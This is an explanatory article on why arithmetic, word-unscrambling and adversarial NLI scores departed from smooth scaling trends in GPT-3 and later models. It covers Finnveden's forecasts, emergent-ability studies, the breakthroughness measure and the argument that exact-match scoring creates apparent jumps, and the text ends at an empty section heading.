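# Arithmetic, Word Scrambling and Adversarial Natural Language Inference as Outliers in Language Model Scaling

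## The three tasks and the trend they broke

In research on how language models improve with size, an outlier task is a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) whose scores depart clearly from the steady trend that most benchmarks follow. Three early examples are arithmetic, unscrambling words, and Adversarial Natural Language Inference (ANLI), a reading test that people wrote to fool language models. All three come from tests of GPT-3, a model OpenAI described in 2020, which had ten times as many parameters as any comparable earlier model. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in eight sizes, and on most tests each larger size did somewhat better than the one below it. Scores on these three tasks instead stayed at or near the level of guessing through much of the size range and improved only near the top.

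### Loss, scaling laws and few-shot testing

A language model predicts text one token at a time. A token can be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) gives the example of "unbelievable", which may be split into "un", "believe" and "able".

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers it uses to turn the text so far into a prediction. The full GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and the smallest version has 125 million. Researchers measure the computation used in training, known as training compute, in FLOP. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* defines one FLOP as a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. A common approximation of training compute is six FLOP per parameter per token of training text. GPT-3 trained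 on 300 billion tokens, which gives a total of about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

Loss measures how well a model predicts text it was not trained on. At each position in the text, the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty is 0 for a probability of 100%, 2.3 for 10%, and 4.6 for 1%. The loss is the average penalty over all the tokens, so lower is better. The fourth-smallest GPT-3 model has a loss of about 2.2, the same as a model that gave every correct token a probability of 11%.

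A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives the loss from model size, training data or training compute. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that when data is plentiful the loss L depends on the number of parameters N roughly as

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

The exponent is small, so the loss falls slowly. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95, and increasing them tenfold reduces it by about 16%. The trends were strikingly regular, and some held over more than seven orders of magnitude. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), which introduced GPT-3, followed the trend with compute for two more orders of magnitude and found only small deviations.

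A scaling law predicts a model's loss, but it does not directly predict how the model will do on a test, as Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* points out. To learn how many sums a model gets right, researchers have to test it. Brown and colleagues did this in several ways, and the most important here is few-shot testing. The prompt contains some solved examples, typically 10 to 100, followed by one unsolved problem. The model continues the text without changing its parameters.

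Scoring depends on the type of question. For multiple-choice questions, Brown and colleagues compared the probabilities the model assigned to the options and took the most likely one as its answer. The chance level is the score expected from guessing, which is one third on a balanced three-way question. When the model writes its own answer, it may be scored by exact match, which gives credit only if the whole answer is right. If the correct sum is 124, an answer of 123 scores zero, the same as an unrelated word.

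### What the tasks ask of a model

"What is 48 plus 76?" is a typical arithmetic question, and only the answer 124 earns credit. Brown and colleagues wrote ten such tests with 2,000 random problems in each. Eight cover addition and subtraction with numbers of two to five digits, one covers two-digit multiplication, and one covers short expressions such as 6+(4*8). Guessing barely helps, since always answering 99, the most common sum of two numbers below 100, would be right once in a hundred times. Memory wouldn't help much either, because Brown and colleagues found only 17 of their 2,000 three-digit additions when they searched the training text.

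The word tasks use 10,000 common English words of five to fourteen letters. In the harder of the two anagram tests, the first and last letters stay in place and the rest are shuffled, so the model receives "criroptuon" and must write "corruption". Those eight inner letters have 10,080 distinct orders, only one of which is correct. The easier anagram test fixes two letters at each end. The other three tests rotate the word ("lyinevitab" for "inevitably"), put a stray symbol or space between its letters, or spell it backwards. Brown and colleagues chose these puzzles because ordinary text was unlikely to contain them, so a model would have to work out the task from the examples in the prompt.

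Each ANLI item pairs a short passage, the context, with a statement, the hypothesis, and the reader picks one of three labels. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) told the people writing the items that entailment means the hypothesis is definitely correct given the context, contradiction means it is definitely incorrect, and neutral means neither. In one item, the context explains that melee weapons are used in close combat, unlike ranged weapons, which work from a distance. The hypothesis is, "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The correct label is contradiction, but the model that the writer was trying to fool predicted entailment. Nie and colleagues built their test sets only from items that a model had answered wrongly. People also find some items difficult, and one of the three who checked the melee item labeled it neutral.

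To test GPT-3, Brown and colleagues replaced the natural language inference labels with the words true, false and neither, and treated each item as multiple choice. Random guessing therefore scores 33%, compared with close to zero on the other two tasks.

### How Finnveden built his chart

Brown and colleagues published all these scores, but mostly as separate graphs of accuracy against model size. Lukas Finnveden put them on one chart in his 2020 LessWrong forum post, *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*. He was trying to forecast how much better even larger models would do, and found the three outliers in the process.

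Finnveden took the few-shot scores of all eight models and sorted the benchmarks into 11 categories, including translation, reading comprehension, common sense reasoning, arithmetic, scrambling and ANLI. He plotted one line for each category, partly to stop arithmetic from dominating the average. Arithmetic had ten tests, while the average category had about four and a half. OpenAI's overall chart averaged over benchmarks, so the sudden improvement in arithmetic bent the curve upwards at the end. Finnveden's average over categories bends upwards much less. He thought equal weights were better but far from ideal, since they count one unusual set of word analogies as heavily as a standard suite of eight language tests.

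Raw accuracies don't compare well across categories, because 33% is worthless on ANLI and impressive on anagrams. So he normalised them:

normalised score = (accuracy − chance level) / (assumed maximum − chance level)

A model scoring at chance gets 0 and a model at the assumed maximum gets 1. On a three-way test with a maximum of 100%, an accuracy of 50% becomes 0.25. Finnveden partly guessed the maximums. He set them about 5% above the human score where one existed, and chose somewhat arbitrarily for translation, which has its own scoring scale. He called the procedure rough. Its main effect is to shift chance performance on the multiple-choice tests to 0, so an error in a maximum would change the vertical scale of a line but would not make a flat line look steep.

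He plotted the normalised score against the logarithm of each model's loss, which he read off a graph in the GPT-3 paper. Loss is a power of the number of parameters, so equal distances along the logarithmic axis correspond to equal multiples of model size. Cutting loss by 5% takes one doubling of model size at any point on the axis. Equal distances also correspond to equal multiples of data and compute, though the multiples differ.

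### Why loss and not size

Finnveden plotted scores against loss instead of the number of parameters because all eight GPT-3 models trained on the same 300 billion tokens, whatever their size. Kaplan and colleagues had estimated that a model eight times larger needs only about five times the data. By that rule, if 300 billion tokens suit the largest GPT-3, between one and two billion would be enough for the smallest. The small models were therefore better than their size alone would suggest, and had used far more compute than models of that quality need. This makes a line through scores plotted against size too flat, so it would underrate what larger models can do when developers divide their compute sensibly between size and data. Loss avoids this problem because it reflects both a model's size and how much text it has learned from. Finnveden could then use a scaling law to work out how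 much compute each further step would take.

This only works if loss is a good stand-in for performance on tests. Finnveden called that his crucial assumption and said it would fail if small models trained on a lot of data did systematically better or worse at tasks than large models trained on little, even though both predicted text equally well. He did not assume that all tasks improve at the same speed.

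Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) later tested this assumption directly in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models of 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same text, with the same tokenizer (the procedure that cuts text into tokens) and architecture. On 12 sets of test questions, models with equal loss scored about equally, regardless of size or length of training. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), later work found that the match between loss and capability holds across changes of scale, architecture and even tokenizer as long as the pretraining data stays fixed. The match is looser when the data differs, and *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) points to models with almost identical loss and substantially different scores.

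The condition holds for Finnveden's eight models, since they shared their training data. Larger GPT-3 models always had lower loss, so switching from size to loss changed the spacing of the points but not their order. Tasks that were flat for the small models and steep for the large ones would look that way on either axis. The assumption matters much more when someone extends the lines to future models or adds another company's model to the chart.

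### Eight similar lines and three odd ones

Finnveden was surprised by how similar most categories were. Their lines looked reasonably straight, rose at similar rates, and began and ended at similar heights, even though translating Romanian and answering trivia have little obvious in common. He attributed some of this to selection, because researchers tend to keep benchmarks that are neither trivial nor far too hard for the models of the time.

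Arithmetic, scrambling and ANLI did not fit the trend. The first two did not improve at first, then improved very quickly. On two-digit addition, the second-largest model got about half the problems right and the largest got all of them. ANLI stayed flat for longer, and only the full GPT-3 showed a slight improvement. In Finnveden's words, it "just barely manages to start on an s-curve", a curve that starts flat, rises steeply and flattens again near the maximum.

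Word scrambling is the least clear-cut of the three outliers. Brown and colleagues looked at the same scores, plotted against model size for each test, and described the improvement as generally smooth.

Three exceptions in eleven may not be unusual. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed published data on how task scores follow from loss and found a close fit to a linear trend in only 39% of cases. Finnveden's lines are averages over several benchmarks, and averaging hides a lot of irregularity, so the two results can both be right. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) also starts from the observation that benchmark accuracy, unlike loss, does not vary predictably with scale. Other tasks may be irregular too, with arithmetic, scrambling and ANLI standing out because their irregularity was large enough to remain visible after averaging.

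### The "trick" reading

Finnveden attributed the sudden gains on arithmetic and scrambling to how narrow the tasks are. Each has a trick, and a model that starts to get it can apply it to nearly every problem in the test, so the score rises sharply. Reading comprehension has no single trick, and progress there is the sum of many small gains. He concluded that further scaling might surprise us if the tasks that would transform the economy are as narrow as addition, but that the steady average is the better guide for forecasts if most of the value lies in doing well across a wide range of tasks. He moved towards expecting fewer surprises from scaling alone.

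The idea is plausible, but it is inferred from the shape of two lines with eight points each, and GPT-3's scores give it mixed support. Brown and colleagues noticed that wrong answers in arithmetic often came from a failure to carry a 1, which looks like a calculation error rather than a failed lookup. But a model that had mastered column addition should manage four digits nearly as well as two, and GPT-3 got only about a quarter of the four-digit sums right. None of the eight models could restore a word spelled backwards either, although reversal has the simplest rule of the letter puzzles. If the largest model had learned a general method, it worked only on a narrow range of problems.

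He explained ANLI separately. He would not have predicted that GPT-like models would do so badly on it, and he assumed they did because its writers had looked for items that a model gets wrong. Brown and colleagues noted that GPT-3 was also weak on other tasks that involve comparing two pieces of text, and suggested that a model which reads only from left to right may be at a disadvantage on them. On one of those tasks, RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, only the largest GPT-3 did convincingly better than chance. That result makes it harder to attribute all of ANLI's low score to adversarial question-writing.

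The three tasks may have stood out for different reasons. Exact-match marking might hide slow progress in arithmetic and anagrams, but not in adversarial natural language inference, which is a three-way choice. Tokens that bundle several digits or letters together might be an obstacle in the first two tasks and hardly matter in the third. Another question is whether a model has to learn a real procedure for adding and unscrambling or only a collection of shortcuts that covers most of the test. The last question is how to make a forecast while the line is still flat. A flat line gives little hint of when it will turn upwards, and Finnveden warned that noisy data rarely shows where an S-curve will bend until well after it has done so.

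## Scores by model size, from GPT-3 to current models

An appendix to the GPT-3 paper gives every model's score on every test. It is more useful here than the published graphs or Finnveden's category lines because it lists each test separately and gives the low scores exactly. The table below shows the few-shot scores for arithmetic and the word puzzles, in percent, and the ANLI scores come later. Brown and colleagues put 50 solved examples in the prompt for arithmetic and ANLI, and 100 for the word puzzles.

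| Test | 125M | 350M | 760M | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 2.0 | 4.1 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 55.5 | 100 |
| Three-digit addition | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 8.4 | 80.4 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 1.4 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 4.3 | 6.1 | 7.1 | 29.2 |
| Rotated letters | 4.6 | 9.3 | 10.7 | 14.5 | 16.7 | 21.9 | 27.7 | 37.9 |
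| Easier anagrams | 1.9 | 4.8 | 7.6 | 9.9 | 12.6 | 18.9 | 25.6 | 39.7 |
| Harder anagrams | 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 8.4 | 15.1 |
| Inserted symbols | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2.2 | 4.2 | 6.6 | 11.0 | 27.3 | 67.2 |
| Reversed words | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Scores on the three outliers change with model size in different ways. Arithmetic scores stay low up to 6.7 billion parameters and then rise sharply. Of the five word puzzles, three improve at every size, one improves suddenly, and one stays near zero. ANLI scores stay at chance for every model except the largest.

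### Arithmetic

Each test had 2,000 problems, so the percentage scores can be converted to numbers of right answers. On three-digit addition, the eight GPT-3 models, from smallest to largest, solved 3, 9, 6, 11, 15, 18, 168 and 1,608 problems. The model with 6.7 billion parameters was 54 times as large as the one with 125 million and solved 15 more problems. The next model, about twice as large again, solved 150 more, and the largest solved another 1,440.

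Two-digit addition started to improve earlier. The standard error, which measures how much a score varies with the random sample of problems, is below one percentage point for all the low scores on this test, so chance does not explain the rise from 2.0% to 11.9%. The small models improved about sixfold on both addition tests, but they started so low that the gain is hard to see on a chart that runs from 0 to 100. Finnveden wrote in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* that performance on arithmetic and scrambling "doesn't improve at all in the beginning", which is nearly right for arithmetic.

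Accuracy rose sharply at different model sizes for different problems. Two-digit addition gained 43.6 points between the models with 6.7 billion and 13 billion parameters, although the larger is only 1.9 times the size of the smaller. Three-digit addition gained 72 points between 13 billion and 175 billion. The 13-billion model still scored below 10% on every arithmetic test except two-digit addition and subtraction. The full GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, got 25–26% of four-digit problems and 9–10% of five-digit problems right. It scored 21.3% on short expressions with three one-digit numbers. Subtraction was sometimes easier than addition, and the full model got 94.2% of three-digit subtractions right.

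*Predictions for GPT-N*, a forum post that sorted GPT-3's benchmarks by the shape of their curves, classed arithmetic as exponential. A comment on the post argued that arithmetic only looks like a step because of how the GPT-3 paper drew its graph. If growth were exponential, with each doubling of model size multiplying the score by the same factor, that factor would be about 1.4 for three-digit addition over the first six models. The 13-billion-parameter model should then have solved about 24 problems. It solved 168, so the sharp rise is in the scores as well as the graph. "Step" is still too strong a word for two-digit addition, where models scored 12% and 56% before reaching 100%.

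The model size at which accuracy jumps also depends on the number of solved examples in the prompt. With one example, the 13-billion-parameter model got 73.0% of two-digit additions right, well above its 55.5% with fifty. Without examples, it got 15.4%, while the full 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 got 76.9%. If the threshold for having the skill is solving half the problems, the skill therefore appears at 13 billion parameters with one example and at an unknown size between 13 and 175 billion with none.

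### Five word puzzles, three shapes

Finnveden's account of the scrambling results contradicts that of Brown and colleagues, although both looked at the same forty numbers. Brown and colleagues saw "generally smooth improvement with model size", apart from an upward turn on words with inserted symbols.

From the smallest model to the largest, the average score over the five puzzles is 1.4, 3.1, 4.5, 6.4, 8.0, 11.5, 17.9 and 32.1%. It more than doubles at the first step and keeps rising at every later one. Each test used 10,000 words, which keeps the standard error of any single score to half a point or less, so chance can't explain a pattern this regular. Brown and colleagues' description is better, and Finnveden's sentence is wrong about scrambling if taken literally, though he was right that the category's line starts near zero and bends upwards. One puzzle, inserted symbols, contributes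 11 of the 21 points that the average gained after 6.7 billion parameters.

Scores on rotated letters come closest to a straight line, gaining about 3.2 points per doubling of model size over the whole range and 2.7 over the last step. *Predictions for GPT-N* also called this puzzle linear. The anagram scores curve upwards more, but their gains per doubling shrank in the last step. The easier version rose from 25.6% to 39.7% in that step, which covers almost four doublings, so it gained 3.8 points per doubling, compared with 7.0 between the 6.7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models. On the harder version, the gain fell from 3.0 points per doubling to 1.8.

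Accuracy at removing inserted symbols from words did jump with model size, from 11.0% to 27.3% to 67.2% with a hundred examples in the prompt. The prompt mattered here too, but in the opposite direction from two-digit addition. With one example, the 13-billion-parameter model scored only 6.6% and the full model 45.4%, so the rise came later than with a hundred examples.

Accuracy on reversed words stayed below half a percent at every model size. The full GPT-3 restored 44 of 10,000 words, and the 13-billion-parameter model restored 42.

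These curves bear on Finnveden's idea that narrow tasks have a trick, which a model learns all at once. On that account, scores should jump on the two mechanical tasks, removing symbols and reversing letters, but they jumped only on symbol removal. Brown and colleagues pointed out that rotated letters and anagrams have no purely mechanical solution. The scrambled string does not determine the answer, so the model has to search for an English word that fits. Scores on the rotation task and both anagram tasks rose steadily, which is roughly what one would expect if larger models recognise more words from partial evidence, though the scores alone can't establish that.

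All of these scores also depend on both solving the puzzle and working out from the prompt what the puzzle is. Without any examples, the full GPT-3 scored 3.7% on rotated letters and 8.3% on inserted symbols. Scores on either test could rise with model size because larger models handle letters better or because they make better use of the hundred examples.

### How far ANLI is from chance

The three rounds of ANLI are three separate test sets. Nie and colleagues put 1,000 items in each of the first two and 1,200 in the third, with all three labels equally common. For a model that guesses, the standard error of the score is

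standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the chance of a right answer and n is the number of items. With p = 1/3 this gives 1.49 percentage points for rounds 1 and 2 and 1.36 points for round 3. The eight models' few-shot scores, in percent, were:

| Model size | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 32.1 | 35.7 | 35.0 |
| 350M | 32.5 | 33.8 | 34.4 |
| 760M | 30.9 | 32.1 | 35.1 |
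| 1.3B | 32.5 | 31.4 | 36.0 |
| 2.7B | 33.5 | 32.6 | 32.7 |
| 6.7B | 33.1 | 33.3 | 33.9 |
| 13B | 33.3 | 32.6 | 34.5 |
| 175B | 36.8 | 34.0 | 40.2 |

The full GPT-3 scored 36.8% in round 1, 3.5 points or 2.3 standard errors above chance. It scored 34.0% in round 2, less than half a standard error above chance, and 40.2% in round 3, 6.9 points or 5.0 standard errors above. A guessing model would land as far from chance as the round 3 score less than once in a million tries, so luck does not explain that result. The round 1 result is weaker evidence than 2.3 standard errors suggests, because guessing produces a deviation that large about once in fifty scores and the table has 24 ANLI scores. Rounds 1 and 2 pooled give 35.4% on 2,000 items, just under two standard errors above chance.

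The smaller models' scores are consistent with guessing. All 21 are within two standard errors of one third, the score expected by chance, and they average 33.4%. On round 3 alone the smaller models averaged 34.5%, slightly better than chance, but the full GPT-3 scored more than four standard errors above even that.

Brown and colleagues based their own estimate for round 3 on a development set of 1,500 items, with a standard error of 1.2 points. Nie and colleagues list 1,200 items each for the development and test sets. The discrepancy hardly matters, since using 1,500 items would put the score further from chance, at 5.6 standard errors.

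The evidence that ANLI scores rise with model size comes mainly from one model in one round, and from one way of prompting. The same model scored 34.5% in round 3 with no examples and 35.1% with one example, both within the range of guessing. Brown and colleagues put the graph of round 3 in the body of their paper and the graphs of rounds 1 and 2 in the appendix. Their remark that GPT-3 closed almost half the gap between chance and the best specially trained model is true of round 3, where the best model scored 48.3%, but GPT-3 closed about 9% of the gap in round 1 and about 4% in round 2.

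It is also odd that GPT-3 scored highest on round 3, which Nie and colleagues found was the hardest round for the models they trained. Round 3 draws on a wider mix of texts, including news, fiction and court transcripts, and GPT-3 may have done better on some of these than on encyclopedia passages.

### Did other models make the same jumps?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. In practice, the researchers looked for scores that stay near random up to some model size and then rise well above random, and they recorded the size and training compute of the first model to do so. By this standard, GPT-3 acquired three-digit addition and subtraction at 13 billion parameters and the four- and five-digit versions at 175 billion.

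The standard is generous, since it credits the 13-billion-parameter model with three-digit addition even though the model got only 8.4% of these problems right in the GPT-3 paper. The threshold is also an upper bound, because the GPT-3 results show only that performance changed somewhere between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters.

Wei and colleagues used a different arithmetic test, from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks from many contributors. It combines three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication, and the prompt includes two solved examples. GPT-3 scored close to zero until 13 billion parameters (2 × 10²² FLOP of training compute), where its score rose sharply. This adds little to the original finding, which came from the same family of models. The result for LaMDA, a family of dialogue models that Google trained separately, is more useful because it shows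 the same pattern in a second family. LaMDA also scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of compute, but its score rose sharply at 68 billion parameters and 10²³ FLOP, about five times the size and compute at which GPT-3 improved.

That is good evidence for the shape but poor evidence for any fixed threshold. Wei and colleagues warned that the model size at which an ability appears is not permanent and that better training data, for example, could lower it.

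They reported a similar jump, at around the same scale, on a BIG-Bench test of recovering a word from its scrambled letters. Wei's follow-up list, *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, includes word unscrambling among the abilities that emerged with the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA model. GPT-3's anagram scores, by contrast, rose steadily from the smallest model up. The BIG-Bench prompts contained two examples and GPT-3's contained a hundred, and the tests also scrambled words differently. Either difference could explain why only one test showed a jump. Wei's list doesn't include reversing a word, so it doesn't show at what size any family of models learned to do it.

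ANLI is not on the list either, but models larger than GPT-3 beat chance on two related tests. TruthfulQA asks questions that tempt a model into false answers, and its writers chose them to be hard for GPT-3, much as ANLI's writers targeted other models. No size of GPT-3 beat chance on it. DeepMind's Gopher models also stayed at chance until the largest, with 280 billion parameters, scored more than 20% above random. Word in Context asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 scored at chance, and Brown and colleagues suspected that reading from left to right hurt it on both this test and ANLI. Google's PaLM also reads from left to right, but it rose well above chance on Word in Context when it grew from 62 to 540 billion parameters. Reading direction therefore did not prevent success on that test, which makes it a less convincing explanation for ANLI.

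Wei counted 67 emergent tasks in BIG-Bench, about a third of the collection, so sudden improvement was not rare. This is further evidence that three outliers in eleven categories is not unusual, although Finnveden and Wei used different criteria. A weakness of the count is that most of the jumps consist of one point at the right-hand edge of a graph, as with ANLI. Of the 67 tasks, 48 appear under the largest model of a family (15 under GPT-3's, 8 under LaMDA's and 25 under PaLM's).

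### A number for suddenness

The organisers of BIG-Bench also devised a measure of sudden improvement, which they called breakthroughness. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, used it to pick out the most abrupt scaling curves in their own experiments. It compares the total improvement with the typical step from one model size to the next:

breakthroughness = (highest score − lowest score) / √(median of the squared steps)

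The sign turns negative if the highest score belongs to a smaller model than the lowest. For GPT-3's eight sizes there are seven steps, and the denominator is simply the middle one when they are ranked by size, ignoring direction. A straight line with seven equal steps therefore gets a 7. If most steps are tiny and one or two are huge, the median stays tiny and the ratio becomes large. Applied to GPT-3's scores, the formula gives these values:

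| Test | Total rise (points) | Median step (points) | Breakthroughness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition | 80.3 | 0.25 | 321 |
| Two-digit addition | 98.0 | 3.0 | 33 |
| Inserted symbols | 67.1 | 2.4 | 28 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 27.9 | 1.4 | 20 |
| Harder anagrams | 14.6 | 0.9 | 16 |
| Easier anagrams | 37.8 | 2.9 | 13 |
| ANLI round 3 | 7.5 | 0.9 | 8 |
| Rotated letters | 33.3 | 4.6 | 7 |
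| Reversed words | 0.4 | 0.06 | 7 |

The ranking mostly matches how the curves look. Arithmetic and inserted symbols rank highest, the anagram curves bend moderately, and the curve for rotated letters is nearly straight. The scrambling tasks cover nearly the whole range from steady to sudden improvement, which is a good reason not to treat them as one task.

The measure does badly on ANLI. Round 3 gets an 8, hardly more than a straight line would get, because the guessing models' scores vary by about a point and this noise inflates the median step. Round 2 gets −4 because the smallest model happened to have the highest score. Reversed words and rotated letters get the same value, even though accuracy rose from about zero to 38% on rotated letters and stayed near zero on reversed words. Three-digit addition gets 321 and two-digit addition gets 33, but this doesn't mean the improvement on three-digit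 addition was ten times as sudden. The denominator for three-digit addition is a quarter of a percentage point, or five right answers out of 2,000, so a few lucky answers would change the value a lot.

*Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), written by one of BIG-Bench's 450 contributors, reports that the benchmark's tasks that depend on knowledge or memory improved gradually with model size, while those with several steps or brittle scoring tended to improve suddenly at a particular size. Arithmetic has both features, since a sum takes several steps and the tests use exact match. Working out how much of the sudden improvement comes from the scoring requires the models' actual answers as well as their scores.

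### Arithmetic after GPT-3

Comparing GPT-3's arithmetic scores with those of later models takes care, because GPT-3 had to give the sum directly, while later models usually write out intermediate steps first or pass the calculation to a tool. Wei and colleagues cite an experiment with LaMDA models that had extra training in writing their working on a "scratchpad". The scratchpad began to help with eight-digit addition at 40 million parameters, a third of the size of the smallest GPT-3. The largest GPT-3, answering directly, got about one five-digit sum in ten right. The extra training makes the comparison unfair, but it shows that writing out steps can greatly lower the size at which models begin to improve.

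For this reason, Ni's survey *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) separates direct answers from extended reasoning. It reports that leading models score above 95% on GSM8K, a test of multi-step school word problems, and can do competition mathematics. Yet they still make mistakes on elementary operations, such as adding large integers, handling fractions and scientific notation, and deciding whether 9.11 is larger than 9.9.

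Ni sorts such failures into two kinds. In failures of representation, the model does not connect the written number to its size, as with 9.11 and 9.9. In failures of procedure, the model represents the numbers correctly but carries out the operation wrongly. These include subtraction with the wrong sign, weak division, and failure to extend a method to numbers longer than those seen in training. Ni argues that scale helps modestly with representation, but that procedure often stops improving unless developers change the training data or the model's design.

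GPT-3's addition scores already declined with length in 2020, from 100% at two digits to about 10% at five. A later model's failure on long integers looks like the same decline starting at a greater length. If so, arithmetic is more a series of tests than a single skill that models lacked and then gained, with scores rising separately on each test and later for longer sums. GPT-3's sharp improvement at three digits and its near-failure at five would be two stages of one process. The GPT-3 table fits this reading well, since two-digit addition scores rise about one model size before three-digit scores.

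The survey supports a weaker conclusion about the newest models, because the diagnostic tests it draws on come from 2024 and 2025, and several of the studies behind its general claims are older. Models have improved so quickly since then that a failure from those years may no longer occur. Ni's account is best read as a list of the cases where arithmetic stayed unreliable longest, after short sums were no longer a problem.

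### Gaps in the record

Each of GPT-3's second through seventh model sizes is 1.7 to 2.8 times as large as the one before, but the eighth is 13 times as large as the seventh. That gap covers more than a third of the range on a logarithmic axis. The three-digit addition score rose 72 points between those two models. It may have risen steadily, by about 19 points with each doubling in size, or nearly all of the gain may have come within one doubling. Models with roughly 26, 52 and 104 billion parameters would have shown which, but OpenAI did not report any.

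Leaving out the largest model helps show how much the results depend on the gap in size between it and the next largest. For the remaining seven sizes, a straight line has a breakthroughness of 6. Two-digit addition still scores 21 and three-digit addition 36, so arithmetic scores were already bending sharply before the gap. Breakthroughness falls to 12 for inserted symbols, to between 8 and 9 for the two anagram tests, and to 5 for rotated letters, and ANLI scores no longer rise at all.

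Researchers can also get more points by saving copies of a model during training and testing each one. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) did this with OPT, a family of models from Meta with up to 175 billion parameters. The study picked six of 74 multiple-choice tasks in BIG-Bench on which performance seemed to jump when only the finished models were compared. Over the course of training, performance on those six improved smoothly, though it fluctuated a good deal on individual tasks. Accuracy began to rise quickly once the loss fell below about 2.1, whatever the size of the model. Some apparent jumps therefore result from measuring at too few points. The study tested no tasks where the model writes its own answer, so it doesn't show whether three-digit addition would have looked equally smooth with more points.

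More data points would not make up for the lack of repeated training runs. OpenAI trained each size of GPT-3 once, and the standard errors for ANLI and the sums cover only luck in the choice of questions, not luck in training, such as the random numbers a model starts from. Zhao and colleagues found that luck in training can decide whether a small model of a given size shows a leap at all. Testing the same eight models with other prompts does not help, because the effects of a lucky training run would be present in every test. LaMDA provides a partial check for arithmetic, because it is a separately trained family that also leapt. The GPT-3 record has no such check for ANLI. If OpenAI had trained the 175-billion-parameter model a second time, its round 3 score might have been 40% again, or it might have been 35%.

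## The same answers marked with finer measures

GPT-3's arithmetic and word-puzzle scores all come from exact match, which gives no partial credit. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that this kind of marking accounts for many of the sudden jumps reported. On their account, models improve steadily, and the researcher's choice of metric makes the improvement look sudden. Small tests add to this effect because a model that is right once in a thousand tries looks the same as one that is never right.

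### How steady progress becomes a jump

Suppose an answer has k digits and a model gets each digit right with probability p. If a mistake in one digit makes a mistake in another neither more nor less likely, the probability that the whole answer is right is

exact match ≈ p × p × … × p = p^k

For a five-digit answer, raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 increases the score from 3% to 17%. Raising p by another 0.2, to 0.9, increases the score to 59%.

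Schaeffer and colleagues connect p to model size through the loss. The loss on a digit is −ln p. If it falls as a power of the number of parameters N, as a model's overall loss does, then for some constants c and a

exact match ≈ exp(−k × (c / N)^a)

The score stays near zero while k × (c / N)^a is large and climbs once that quantity drops to around 1, so scores on longer answers start to climb at larger model sizes. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) gives the increase in size as a factor of k^(1/a). With a = 1, a model must be three times as large to score as well on three-digit answers as on one-digit answers. With a = 0.5, it must be nine times as large.

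A measure that gives partial credit should remove the leap in scores. For arithmetic, Schaeffer and colleagues chose token edit distance, the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the right one. If each digit is a token, 123 is at distance 1 from 124. For an answer of k tokens, each correct with probability p, the average distance is roughly k × (1 − p), which falls in a straight line as p rises.

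### Re-marking the GPT-3 family

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on the GPT-3 models that OpenAI offered to the public in 2023, including InstructGPT, which had further training to follow instructions. They used two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, with two solved examples in the prompt. As model size increased, exact-match scores on answers of four or five digits jumped. When they marked the same answers by token edit distance, performance improved smoothly. They also wrote more test problems and found that even the smallest models were right more often than chance.

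The last result is well supported, and OpenAI's own record is consistent with it. The 350-million-parameter model solved nine of 2,000 three-digit addition problems. On a test of 200 problems, it would probably have solved one or none.

The smooth curves are weaker evidence because the public family had only four sizes: 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest is 26 times the size of the next largest, and the gap between them leaves out the 13-billion-parameter model, where scores on three-digit addition had started to climb in 2020. Four points with that spacing aren't enough to tell a steady rise from a bend.

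Their second study covered BIG-Bench, whose tasks use 39 preferred metrics. They applied the breakthroughness formula and found possible jumps under at most five of the 39. In Wei's hand-made list of emergent tasks, more than 92% of the jumps appeared under two metrics, exact match and ordinary multiple-choice accuracy. This fits their argument, but how strongly it supports it depends on how many BIG-Bench results used those two metrics. If nine in ten did, about nine in ten jumps would appear under them even if the choice of metric had no effect.

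A more direct test used LaMDA, whose outputs BIG-Bench had published. Schaeffer and colleagues took the multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA's scores had jumped and re-marked its answers with the Brier score. For a question with two outcomes this is (1 − p)², where p is the probability the model gave to the right one, so it changes whenever p does. With this measure, the jumps disappeared. Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps by changing the measure. Small image-recognition networks improved gradually at classifying single images, but their scores jumped when credit required every image in a set to be right.

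The preprint of *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* called metric choice "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities". The final version calls it possibly responsible for some of them, and the experiments support only this weaker claim. In both versions, Schaeffer and colleagues say they are not ruling out emergent abilities in language models.

### Three-digit addition, digit by digit

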